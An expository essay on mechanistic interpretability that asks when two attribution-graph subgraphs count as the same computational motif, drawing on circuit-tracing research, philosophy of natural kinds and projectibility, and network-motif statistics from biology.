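# When two attribution subgraphs count as the same computational motif

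## Attribution graphs and the question of when two parts of them are the same

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal activity produces its outputs. One of its tools is the attribution graph, a directed graph for a single prompt (the text given to a language model). The nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity, and the weighted edges estimate how much each piece contributed to later ones and, in the end, to one word of output. Two companion papers from the AI company Anthropic brought the method to wide attention in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) set out the procedure, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

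People who read many attribution graphs notice that a small arrangement of nodes in one graph resembles an arrangement in another. They call both arrangements instances of one motif, a pattern of computation that recurs in different circuits or on different prompts. (A circuit is a sparse subgraph of a model's computation that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour.) But "the same motif" might mean the same wiring, the same internal units, the same response to an experiment or the same job, and two subgraphs can match in one of these respects but differ in another.

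### Features and the replacement model

Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words, word fragments, punctuation marks) and predict the next one. A transformer has a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes the information at each position with many artificial neurons. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, a running vector at each position that later layers read.

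Many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to use as units of analysis. The common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore usually train an auxiliary network to re-express the model's activity in other units, called features. A feature responds to a recognisable property of the text, such as the word "Dallas", a mention of Texas, or a point where the name of a capital city is about to come.

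The auxiliary network in *Circuit Tracing* is a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP block: it takes in what the block reads and tries to reproduce what the block writes, with only a few features active at a time. In the cross-layer version a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In symbols,

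$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ the imitation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the error of the imitation plus a penalty on feature activity. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and it left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

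Replacing the MLP neurons with the features produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a smaller, 18-layer research model on a varied set of prompts, after removing the easiest cases. The best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the remaining prompts. The graphs therefore describe the replacement model, which is a fairly rough approximation of the original until further corrections are added.

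Researchers also disagree about which unit to use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits directly on MLP neurons and found that these were as sparse as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, a related kind of auxiliary network. Two more papers supported using neurons in November 2026. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argued that neurons are sparse, predictable and open to short descriptions. The choice of unit complicates judgments of sameness because two analysts who study the same prompt in the same model, one with neurons and one with transcoder features, will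 draw graphs that share no internal nodes.

### From one prompt to one graph

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes to the replacement model to supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each other position) and the normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The corrected model matches the original's outputs exactly only on that prompt, and it is not guaranteed to produce them by the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which is close to a function near one point and less accurate farther away.

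Freezing has a purpose. Once these quantities stay put, everything between one feature and the next is linear; *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which carries the method over to a model that also processes images, describes the model as locally linear around the one input. Contributions then simply add up. The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features (one node for each feature at each position), the error nodes and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

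$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all linear routes from source to target, through the residual stream and through the outputs of attention heads. Suppose a Texas feature has activation 4 and the routes from it to a "say Austin" feature have a combined strength of 0.5. The edge weight is 2, and the Texas feature supplies 2 units of the target's input. All the edges into a feature sum to its total input before the threshold, and a negative edge means inhibition.

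Both the activation and $w_{s \to t}$ depend on the prompt, the latter because some of the routes run through attention. The same two features can therefore have a heavy edge between them on one prompt and almost none on another. Freezing attention also removes part of the explanation. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show how the model matched the second "Aunt" with the first.

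Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence of each node on every other along paths of all lengths. They score each node by its influence on the output tokens, weighted by the probability of those tokens, and keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the total. A similar cut, at 98%, removes the weaker edges. The number of nodes typically falls about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

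Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they picked them by hand to keep the graphs readable. For one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. Because the threshold affects the shape of a pruned graph, it can also affect whether two pruned graphs look the same. A feature missing from a pruned graph may still have been active.

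### Supernodes

Many of the surviving nodes nearly duplicate one another. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or capitalisations. Only the word's initial D matters here, so an analyst can merge the three into a supernode, a group of features that one treats as a single node because they seem to play the same role.

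There is no single rule for grouping features. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that respond to similar text, sometimes features with similar effects on the output, and sometimes features with similar edges, depending on which similarity matters for their claim. They tried automatic clustering and found that no method covered all the groupings they needed. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective".

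Analysts would find it hard to do without grouping features, though. A search across twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each candidate fired on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders gave narrower features. This is feature splitting, where the transcoder divides one concept among several specific features. The twelve prompts therefore share a "say during" step only if the analyst groups related features rather than requiring identical ones, which makes the step partly the analyst's own construction. More recent tools such as *ADAG* (2026) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automate the grouping and naming.

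### The Dallas graph

The best-known attribution graph comes from the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised the completion.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both a two-step route and a shortcut alongside it. In their diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group labeled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both have edges directly to the output, and both also activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the probability of the output "Austin". The shortcut consists of direct positive edges from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" group, bypassing Texas.

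The procedure computed a list of active features, a weight for every edge and a ranking by influence. The word "Texas" came from the researchers, who looked at passages on which each feature fires, gave the feature a rough name, and decided which features belonged together. One member of the Texas group, for instance, fires on text about law and government in Texas. Its legal side has little to do with this prompt, so counting it as a Texas feature was a judgment, though a reasonable one. The researchers also chose which groups and paths to draw. They noticed a late feature that lowers the probability of "Austin" just when that word is likely, and they say they are uncertain what such features do. They describe their diagrams in general as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

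The researchers fixed their groups of features before testing them, and experiments on the original model, including swapping in another state's features, supported the main steps. The two-step route is therefore probably not an artefact of how the groups were named. The experiments don't show whether other researchers would have grouped the features the same way.

Arora and colleagues traced a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, that *ADAG* describes as "very similar" to the one in Haiku. In both, the model first retrieves the state, then its capital. The two models have separate weights and the two studies used different kinds of unit, so the similarity cannot be in the features themselves.

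### Recurring structures, and why single graphs cannot settle the matter

Lindsey and colleagues list several recurring structures in their paper. Most graphs run from features tied to input words, through more abstract features, to features tied to output words. Often one node influences another along several paths of different lengths, as Dallas does with Austin. They compare this to the coherent feedforward loop, a wiring pattern in the biologist Uri Alon's taxonomy that is common in biological systems. In this loop, one element affects another both directly and through an intermediate, with the same sign on both routes. They also describe "default" circuits, which stay active unless something suppresses them. In one, features for the Assistant's side of a dialogue activate "can't answer" features; in another, generic features for names activate "unknown name" features. They also report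 that a single feature is often active at many neighbouring positions, with much the same edges at each.

The list is based on impressions from reading many graphs and gives no counts. It also uses different standards of sameness. Feedforward loops share the same wiring, default circuits do similar things with different features, and the repeated feature is a single feature that appears in several places.

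Each of the graphs behind the list also covers only one prompt. In an August 2025 joint review of circuit research by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y. Similarly, it can show the steps from Dallas to Austin, but not how the model stores facts in general. They point out that researchers have often gained this more general knowledge by studying many related prompts and distilling what they share. The review lists as an open question whether researchers can merge graphs into a more global picture.

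Merging two attribution graphs requires deciding which node in one corresponds to which node in the other. This is hard even for two phrasings of the same fact, because the words fall at different positions and the nodes don't line up. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) avoids this problem by tracking features instead of nodes. It adds up each feature's scores over all positions in a prompt, divides by that prompt's median, and discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings. This procedure is already a rule for what counts as the same, and it is sensible for paraphrases. It helps less with two different facts, because a feature for Texas has no obvious counterpart in a graph about California unless one pairs features by what they do.

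A single description of the connections between features that held for all prompts might avoid the problem. Ameisen and colleagues call such a global description the "North Star" of circuit research and concede that their own graphs are valid only locally. The chief obstacle is interference. All features communicate through the same residual stream, so a large weight can join two features that never interact on real text, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Progress may also slow at Anthropic, which started this line of work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its team has shifted over the past year from complete decomposition towards research with nearer-term uses in AI safety.

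Extrapolating from a few graphs is also risky. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found that what an attention head does across a broad range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. Counting the features that reappear across prompts, by contrast, gives only a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises, because feature splitting may leave two distinct features serving one mechanism.

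### Four criteria and two pairs of prompts

A claim that a motif recurs therefore needs a stated criterion. Four are in use, often without a name:

- By the structural criterion, two subgraphs are the same motif if their wiring matches, so that one can pair off their nodes and find the same edges between them. Stricter versions also require the labels of the nodes or the signs of the edges to agree.
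- The shared-parts criterion requires the two subgraphs to use the same features, neurons or components, where a component is a coarser unit such as an attention head or a whole MLP block. Overlap comes in degrees, so the analyst also has to say how much is enough.
- On the intervention criterion, what matters is that swapping or removing corresponding parts has corresponding effects. Somebody has to propose which parts correspond before the experiment can begin.
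- Under the functional-role criterion, two subgraphs are the same motif if their parts do the same job in producing the output, such as retrieving an intermediate fact. A person or a language model has to describe that job, and can describe it more broadly or more narrowly.

Two pairs of prompts illustrate the differences. The first pair is the Dallas prompt and "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". Lindsey and colleagues repeated their analysis on the second prompt and drew a graph that they call "analogous" to the first, with Oakland in place of Dallas, California in place of Texas, and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". These two graphs are good candidates for containing the same motif.

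The second pair is the Dallas prompt and the question "How do I make a bomb?", which Haiku refuses to answer in a reply that begins with "I". There, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These and the word "make" activate "making a bomb" features, which in turn activate features for dangerous weapon requests. Those combine with features for a dialogue between a human and an assistant to activate a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which promotes "I". In both diagrams, a word from the prompt activates an intermediate concept, which combines with a second input to promote the first word of the reply, even though recalling a state capital and declining to help with a weapon look like different computations.

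## What a category needs in order to support predictions

Researchers who call the Dallas and Oakland subgraphs the same motif usually hope to learn about one from the other. If suppressing the Texas features changes the answer to the Dallas prompt, they expect suppressing the California features to change the answer to the Oakland prompt. Not every category supports such predictions. Philosophers of science call a category projectible when findings about some of its members give good reason to expect the same of unexamined members.

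### Green, grue and third sons

David Hume argued in the 18th century that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even if we accept predictions from past regularities, there are too many regularities to predict from. Suppose that every emerald examined before some future time *t* is green. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to a thing examined before *t* if it is green, and to any other thing if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they imply different colors for the first emerald dug up after *t*. Everyone expects it to be green. The emeralds examined so far can't be the reason, because they are instances of both hypotheses, so something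 else must make "green" projectible and "grue" not.

Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems artificial depends on which words a speaker starts with. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) mentions, among the explanations he considered, the objection that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in it. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before *t* if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so "green" would be the word with a date in its definition.

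Goodman also gave an example without invented words. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't make it more credible that the other men there are. "Man in this room" is an ordinary and precise description, but it is useless for predicting birth order.

Motifs can have two problems. First, the observed cases may fit more than one label. Suppose an analyst has seen a feature fire on twenty passages, all about the laws of Texas. The labels "Texas" and "Texas law" both fit, and only a passage about some other Texan subject, such as cooking, would separate them. Second, a description may be accurate but support no further predictions. The wiring shared by the Dallas and bomb subgraphs may be like the fact that two people are in the same room, which is true of both but may not help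 predict anything else about either.

### Borrowed entrenchment

Goodman's answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in none. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, Goodman's rule is to prefer the one whose terms have been used more in past predictions. A new term can inherit entrenchment from an older term for the same things or from a more general "parent" term.

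*Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* concludes that entrenchment fails to solve the riddle. Critics often complain that entrenchment only records people's habits and doesn't explain why their predictions came true. Philosophers still propose alternatives. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) identifies projectible sentences with the models that scientists regard as the state of the art, and argues that a real solution has to cover more than the case of grue.

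A more immediate problem for motifs is that their vocabulary is new. The papers that brought attribution graphs to wide attention appeared in March 2025, so analysts have had less than two years to test whether the vocabulary supports predictions. They named the motifs with much older words, such as recalling a fact, refusing a request and reasoning in two steps. People have used those words for centuries to predict successfully what other people will do. Someone with settled views who refuses a request today, for example, will probably refuse a similar one tomorrow. Analysts want to know whether a "refusal" subgraph behaves as consistently, but the familiar word can make it seem as if someone has already found out.

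*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that the word *feature* may refer to a single neuron, a direction in a model's activation space, an element learned by an auxiliary network, or a node in a circuit. A successful prediction about features in one of these senses is little evidence that predictions about features in the other senses will succeed.

An analyst who accepts only categories that sound familiar may also miss some that support predictions. A neural network may rely on patterns that predict well but that people can't see or intuitively grasp. Buckner suggests that explanations in terms of such patterns are unlikely ever to give people the feeling of having understood. If so, some of the most projectible categories of model computation may have no human name.

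### Clusters held together by a mechanism

Another approach looks to the things in a category for what makes it projectible. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, starts from a problem with John Locke's view that sorting things into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". If kinds were nothing more than that, Boyd argues, general knowledge in chemistry would be impossible. We can expect new samples of a substance to behave like old ones only if we have reason to think that they share a hidden structure, and an arbitrary classification gives no such reason. Successful prediction requires "that we accommodate our categories to the causal structure of the world". How closely a definition must fit that structure depends on what people use it for. Boyd expects the definition of "gene" to have few conventional elements and the definition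 of "fish fork" to be largely arbitrary.

Boyd calls many of the categories that meet this demand homeostatic property clusters. Each consists of properties that often occur together and one or more mechanisms that make them do so. Members may lack some of the properties. Biological species are the standard example. Their members resemble one another imperfectly in anatomy, physiology and behaviour, and in sexually reproducing species interbreeding helps to maintain the resemblance. Evolution also produces populations halfway between two species, so a definition that allowed no borderline cases would misrepresent biology. Diseases may also fit the pattern. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* treats the underlying disease process as the mechanism behind a disease's symptoms, biological signature, prognosis and response to treatment. This is why a doctor who recognises a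 disease from its symptoms can predict how the patient will respond to a drug they have never taken.

On Boyd's account, judgments of projectibility are empirical. They rest on background theories and change when those theories do. To accept a hypothesis, people have to rule out only the rivals that are plausible given what they already know. In practice, they can therefore ignore the "grue" hypothesis, since nothing known about emeralds suggests that the ones found after *t* should be blue.

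Shared machinery or training could be the mechanism that holds a motif's cluster together, and the two support different predictions. A model uses the same weights on every prompt, and if the Dallas and Oakland answers both depend on the same "say a capital" features, damaging those features should harm both. Alternatively, a model trained on text full of geographical facts may develop many separate lookups with a similar organisation, because each solves a similar problem. The Oakland subgraph should then still resemble the Dallas one, but damaging one lookup need not affect the other. It is hard to name a shared cause for the Dallas and bomb subgraphs except that the same trained transformer produced both, which gives no reason to expect them to be more alike than any other two subgraphs.

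### When to lump and when to split

Grouping subgraphs by mechanism works only if one can tell when two mechanisms are the same. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) argues that human conventions enter "partly but ineliminably" into decisions about which mechanisms define a kind, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

According to *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021), researchers following Boyd should split schizophrenia into two disorders if it turned out to have two underlying mechanisms, and should lump major and minor depression together if they turned out to share one. The paper then separates three difficulties in Craver's argument, and each has a close counterpart in attribution graphs.

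The boundary problem is how to decide which factors count as parts of the mechanism. An attribution graph leaves out the computation of the attention patterns, and the analyst's pruning threshold determines how much of the rest it includes.

The degree of abstraction problem is how much detail to keep when describing a subgraph. If the middle step of the Dallas subgraph is described as "these Texas features", the Oakland subgraph doesn't match it. If it is described as "the state that contains the city", the Oakland subgraph matches but the bomb prompt's doesn't. If it is described as "an intermediate concept", all of them match.

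Onishi and Serpico call the remaining difficulty the no one-to-one problem. People who acquire HIV in different ways develop the same cluster of symptoms, while late syphilis can take quite different forms even though the original cause is the same. Classifying cases by origin will therefore group them differently than classifying them by present condition. Neural networks raise a similar issue because different mechanisms can carry out the same function.

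Craver, whom Onishi and Serpico quote, argues that any detectable difference inside a mechanism must also make some difference to how the whole mechanism behaves, and that calling a difference too small to matter already depends on what one is interested in. This is his answer to the suggestion that we ignore differences between mechanisms that make no causal difference.

Craver's earlier paper, *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004), examines a popular rule for splitting kinds. Under this rule, if two things can fail independently, separate mechanisms realise them, and because a natural kind has only one realiser, they are two kinds. The usual example is declarative memory (for facts and events) and procedural memory (for skills), each of which can fail while the other survives. The paper explores the limits of this inference, and motifs show why it needs limits. Suppressing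 the Texas features would presumably not change the answer to the Oakland prompt. Applied strictly, the rule would then split the plausible match into two kinds, and eventually into a separate kind for every state.

Onishi and Serpico argue that drawing the causes as a graph does not avoid these choices, because a single causal process can be drawn in several ways. They are replying to Muhammad Ali Khalidi, who has proposed that natural kinds are highly connected nodes in causal networks. Suppose property Q1, together with either Q2 or Q3, produces P. One can draw a single node for "Q1 and either Q2 or Q3", draw one node for "Q1 and Q2" and another for "Q1 and Q3", or keep the properties separate. The drawings can be translated into one another, but they have different numbers of nodes and edges, so which nodes look highly connected depends on the drawing. An analyst who merges features into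 supernodes makes the same kind of choice. Algorithms can do the merging, but Onishi and Serpico note that whoever designs and tunes the algorithm still makes choices, often for practical reasons.

### Kinds relative to a purpose

Some philosophers have responded by dropping the requirement for a mechanism. Onishi and Serpico report that Matthew Slater asks only that the properties form a stable clique. If five friends always go out together and you see three of them at the mall, you can predict that the other two are probably there without knowing why they are friends. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, keeps the mechanisms but gives them a smaller role, arguing that property clusters are how some natural kinds exist but do not define what a natural kind is.

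Slater's proposal would suit an analyst who has counted which properties of subgraphs occur together but doesn't know why they do. Onishi and Serpico object that it gives no reason to expect *new* properties to be shared. Their example is a young planthopper, a jumping insect, in which biologists found tiny interlocking gears that synchronise the legs. The gears were not part of any known clique of properties. A biologist who found them in one young planthopper would still reasonably expect them in others, because such an intricate structure must have some genetic, developmental or selective cause that the others share. This objection has some force for interpretability, where the most useful prediction is often about a kind of experiment that nobody has tried.

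Another response accepts that interests influence classification but denies that this makes kinds arbitrary. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, argue that Boyd's theory neglects many categories that scientists use, and offer an account that allows for the different aims behind scientific classifications. Onishi and Serpico reach a compatible conclusion. People choose the purpose, but whether a classification serves it depends on the world, so several classifications can be legitimate while many others fail. An engineer who wants to find every subgraph that blocks dangerous requests and a researcher who studies factual recall may sort the same subgraphs differently, and each can be wrong about whether the sorting works.

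Sullivan argues in *Neuroscientific kinds through the lens of scientific practice*, however, that the way researchers work in the neurosciences of cognition is not conducive to discovering natural kinds of cognitive capacity. Since neuroscience is the established science nearest to interpretability, interpretability researchers can't assume that their progress on mechanisms will produce good categories.

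### Projectibility as a number

Once the purpose is fixed, one can ask how well a category serves it and expect a number for an answer. Take a criterion *C* for calling two subgraphs the same motif, and a property *Q* that a subgraph may or may not have, such as "suppressing the middle step changes the answer". Let *s* be a subgraph that somebody has already studied and *s′* a new one drawn from some stated population of prompts. The projectibility of *C* for *Q* is then

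$$\mathrm{gain}(C,Q) = P\big(Q(s') \mid Q(s),\ s \sim_C s'\big) - P\big(Q(s')\big)$$

where $s \sim_C s'$ means that *s* and *s′* are the same motif by criterion *C*. The first term is the chance that the new subgraph has *Q*, given that it matches one that does. The second is the base rate, the chance that any new subgraph has *Q*. If the two are equal, knowing about the match is worth nothing.

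An invented example shows how the measure behaves. Suppose researchers know that the Dallas subgraph has *Q*, and they draw 200 new subgraphs from a varied set of prompts. Experiments show that 80 of them have *Q*, a base rate of 40%. The researchers compare three criteria:

- **Loose:** some word activates an intermediate concept, which joins a second input to promote the output.
- **Moderate:** the wiring is the same, and the intermediate concept is a place or person that the prompt describes without naming.
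- **Strict:** at least nine tenths of the active features are the same as in the Dallas subgraph.

| Criterion | New subgraphs that match Dallas | Matches that have *Q* | Chance of *Q* given a match | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 150 | 60 | 40% | 0 |
| Moderate | 50 | 40 | 80% | 40 points |
| Strict | 3 | 3 | 100% | 60 points |

The loose criterion fits three quarters of the sample but does not improve predictions of *Q*, just as knowing that someone is a "man in this room" does not help predict his birth order. The strict criterion has the largest gain, but three subgraphs picked at random would all have *Q* about 6% of the time, so the result might be luck. Even a real gain would be of little use, because the criterion does not help predict *Q* in the other 197 subgraphs. Its 3 matches all have *Q*, compared with 1.2 expected by chance, a difference of only 1.8. Under the moderate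 criterion, 40 matches have *Q*, compared with 20 expected by chance. A report of a gain should therefore include the number of matches.

Philosophers have also discussed the problem of defining categories too strictly. Benjamin Jantzen, whom Onishi and Serpico quote, observes that if one specifies a kind's causal structure at the finest level of detail, induction within the kind "becomes trivial". He instead groups systems by the changes that leave them unaffected. Onishi and Serpico reply that people differ in their allergies and in countless other reactions, so applying this rule without restriction could put every human being in a separate kind.

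The number is informative only if *Q* is not part of *C*. Onishi and Serpico make the general point, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, that membership in a natural kind gives reason to expect shared properties other than those that define the kind. If researchers define a motif partly by the effect of suppressing its middle step, all its members will respond to suppression by definition, and they learn nothing by observing that response. The intervention criterion is the most exposed to this mistake, so a fair test of it would use a property other than the interventions that established the match.

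Researchers also have to settle *C* before they look at the results. Otherwise they could define a motif as a list of the 80 subgraphs they already know have *Q*, which would fit the sample perfectly but predict nothing about the next prompt. An analyst who adjusts the boundaries of a supernode until the known cases fit makes a milder form of the same mistake, perhaps without noticing.

The population affects the result too. If the answer to nearly every prompt in the sample is a state capital, the base rate of *Q* might be 95%, and no criterion could gain more than 5 percentage points. A criterion can also be projectible for one property and useless for another. For example, it might predict the effect of suppression well but not the layer in which the middle step occurs. People choose the property and the population according to their interests, but once they have chosen, the gain is a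 matter of fact.

None of this solves Goodman's riddle, because a gain measured on past prompts fits both the hypothesis that the criterion works and the hypothesis that it works only until some future date. But repeated measurements would show how well a motif itself supports predictions, so analysts would have less need to rely on how well the word they named it after has supported predictions in the past.

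### New prompts, new tasks, new models

The narrowest prediction a category can support is about a new prompt within the same task, such as one about Oakland instead of Dallas. These prompts can differ by a single word, so this is the least a category should predict, and the high base rate of success makes it a weak test of a criterion. A broader prediction extends to a new task, such as from naming state capitals to naming the currency of the country where a given city lies. Grouping the Dallas and bomb subgraphs together implies this broader kind of prediction, because recalling a capital and refusing a request are different tasks.

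The furthest extrapolation is to a different model. Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, asks when circuits in two models do the same thing and proposes five respects in which they might correspond: the effects of removing them, when they arise in training, which layers they occupy, how they relate to other components, and where they lie in the space of possible weights. The list omits an attention head's number within its layer because that number is arbitrary. If one retrained the same model from a different random start, there would be no reason to expect the same head to do the same job.

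Trott tested the scheme on a very simple mechanism, attention heads that attend mainly to the preceding token, in four sizes of the open Pythia models with nine random seeds each. Within a size, these heads appeared at very similar points in training. Across sizes the agreement was weaker but still high, and larger models developed the heads earlier and faster. Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so the results are stronger evidence that the heads behave alike than that they serve the same function.

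New prompts and new tasks within a single model allow the fairest comparison of the four criteria, because all four can yield predictions about the same new subgraphs. Two separately trained models have no features in common unless someone builds a correspondence between them, so the shared-parts criterion can't be applied across them directly, though wiring and functional roles can still be compared.

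## Evidence from wiring: matching the shape of the graphs

Comparing wiring seems like the most objective way to decide whether two subgraphs are the same motif, because a program can do it without knowing what any feature responds to. Biologists have compared networks of genes and neurons this way since the early 2000s, and their experience is a useful guide to what a match in wiring can predict.

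### Looser and stricter matches

The loosest useful test is what mathematicians call subgraph isomorphism. A pattern $H$ occurs in a graph $G$ if one can assign every node of $H$ to a different node of $G$ so that each edge of $H$ falls on an edge of $G$ pointing the same way. If $f$ is the assignment, then

$$(u,v)\in E_H \;\Rightarrow\; (f(u),f(v))\in E_G$$

The induced version of the test also requires that the chosen nodes have no edges beyond those in the pattern. For example, Lindsey and colleagues noticed a feedforward loop in the Dallas graph, with edges A→B, B→C and A→C. Any such loop contains the chain A→B→C, so it passes the basic test for a chain, but the extra edge A→C makes it fail the induced test.

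A stricter match also requires the signs of the edges to agree. Mangan and Alon, in *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif*, distinguish eight types of feedforward loop, because each of the three edges can be positive or negative. Four types are coherent, meaning that the sign of the direct edge equals the product of the signs along the indirect route. In the other four, the two routes have opposite effects on the output node.

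Matched nodes must also belong to the same type, such as token, feature or output, or lie in similar layers. Three nodes can form 13 connected patterns if all nodes are alike, but 273 if there are three types of node. Four nodes can form 199 patterns without types and 13,770 with three types. A match on one of 273 patterns is much less likely to be a coincidence than a match on one of 13, but researchers have to choose the types.

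A match can also show which node corresponds to which. Kashtan, Itzkovitz and colleagues, in *Topological Generalizations of network motifs*, give two nodes the same role if rearranging the pattern's nodes can put one in the other's place without changing the wiring. The feedforward loop has three roles (input, intermediate and output), so the nodes of two such loops can be paired in only one way. If the Dallas and Oakland subgraphs are both feedforward loops, their wiring alone pairs Texas with California. In a three-node cycle, all the nodes have the same role, and the wiring allows three pairings.

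### Counting triads

Finding large patterns is computationally hard, as *A Tutorial in Connectome Analysis* (2011) explains, so researchers usually count small ones. A triad census sorts every set of three nodes in a graph into one of 16 possible wiring arrangements, including the three in which at least one node has no edges. A graph with only 69 nodes has 52,394 sets to sort.

Raw counts are hard to interpret, since a dense graph contains many copies of almost everything. In 2002 Ron Milo, Uri Alon and colleagues therefore compared the counts with those in randomised graphs. The usual way to randomise is to pick two edges, A→B and C→D, swap their endpoints to get A→D and C→B, and repeat many times. Every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges, while the larger arrangement dissolves. The score for pattern $i$ is

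$$Z_i = \frac{N_i - \mathrm{mean}(N_i^{\mathrm{rand}})}{\mathrm{sd}(N_i^{\mathrm{rand}})}$$

If a network has 120 loops and its randomised versions average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, the Z-score is 4. Biologists reserve the word "motif" for patterns with significantly high scores. Interpretability researchers generally use it more loosely, for any pattern that seems to recur.

Z-scores tend to be higher in larger networks. To compare networks of different sizes, Milo and colleagues later divided each score by the length of the whole list of scores:

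$$SP_i = \frac{Z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j Z_j^2}}$$

The result is a significance profile, which summarizes a network's wiring. Cosine similarity compares two profiles, giving 1 for identical profiles and 0 for unrelated ones. Networks from biology, technology, social life and language fell into a few families, with similar profiles within each family. *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applied the same method to artificial networks, comparing Z-scores before and after training.

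### One loop, several behaviours

The feedforward loop is common in the networks by which genes control one another. A protein X switches on the gene for a second protein Y, and X and Y together control a third gene, Z. The loop's behavior depends on how Z combines its two inputs.

Suppose first that Z needs both X and Y, which engineers call an AND gate. When X appears, Y starts to accumulate, but Z stays off until Y passes a threshold $T$. In the simple model that Kashtan and colleagues use, Y builds up towards a maximum $Y_{max}$ and decays at a rate $\alpha$, and the delay is

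$$t_{on} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(1-\frac{T}{Y_{max}}\right)$$

When X disappears, Z switches off at once because one of its two required inputs is gone. *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, by Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon, is named for this asymmetry.

Now let either input be enough, which makes an OR gate. Z switches on as soon as X appears. When X disappears, the remaining Y keeps Z going until it decays below the threshold, which takes

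$$t_{off} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{Y_{max}}{T}\right)$$

Both delays last about 42 minutes if the decay rate is 1 per hour and the threshold is half the maximum. The AND version therefore ignores a 30-minute burst of X, while the OR version stays on through a 30-minute interruption. By Mangan and Alon's analysis, the same three edges with the same signs can delay either switching on or switching off.

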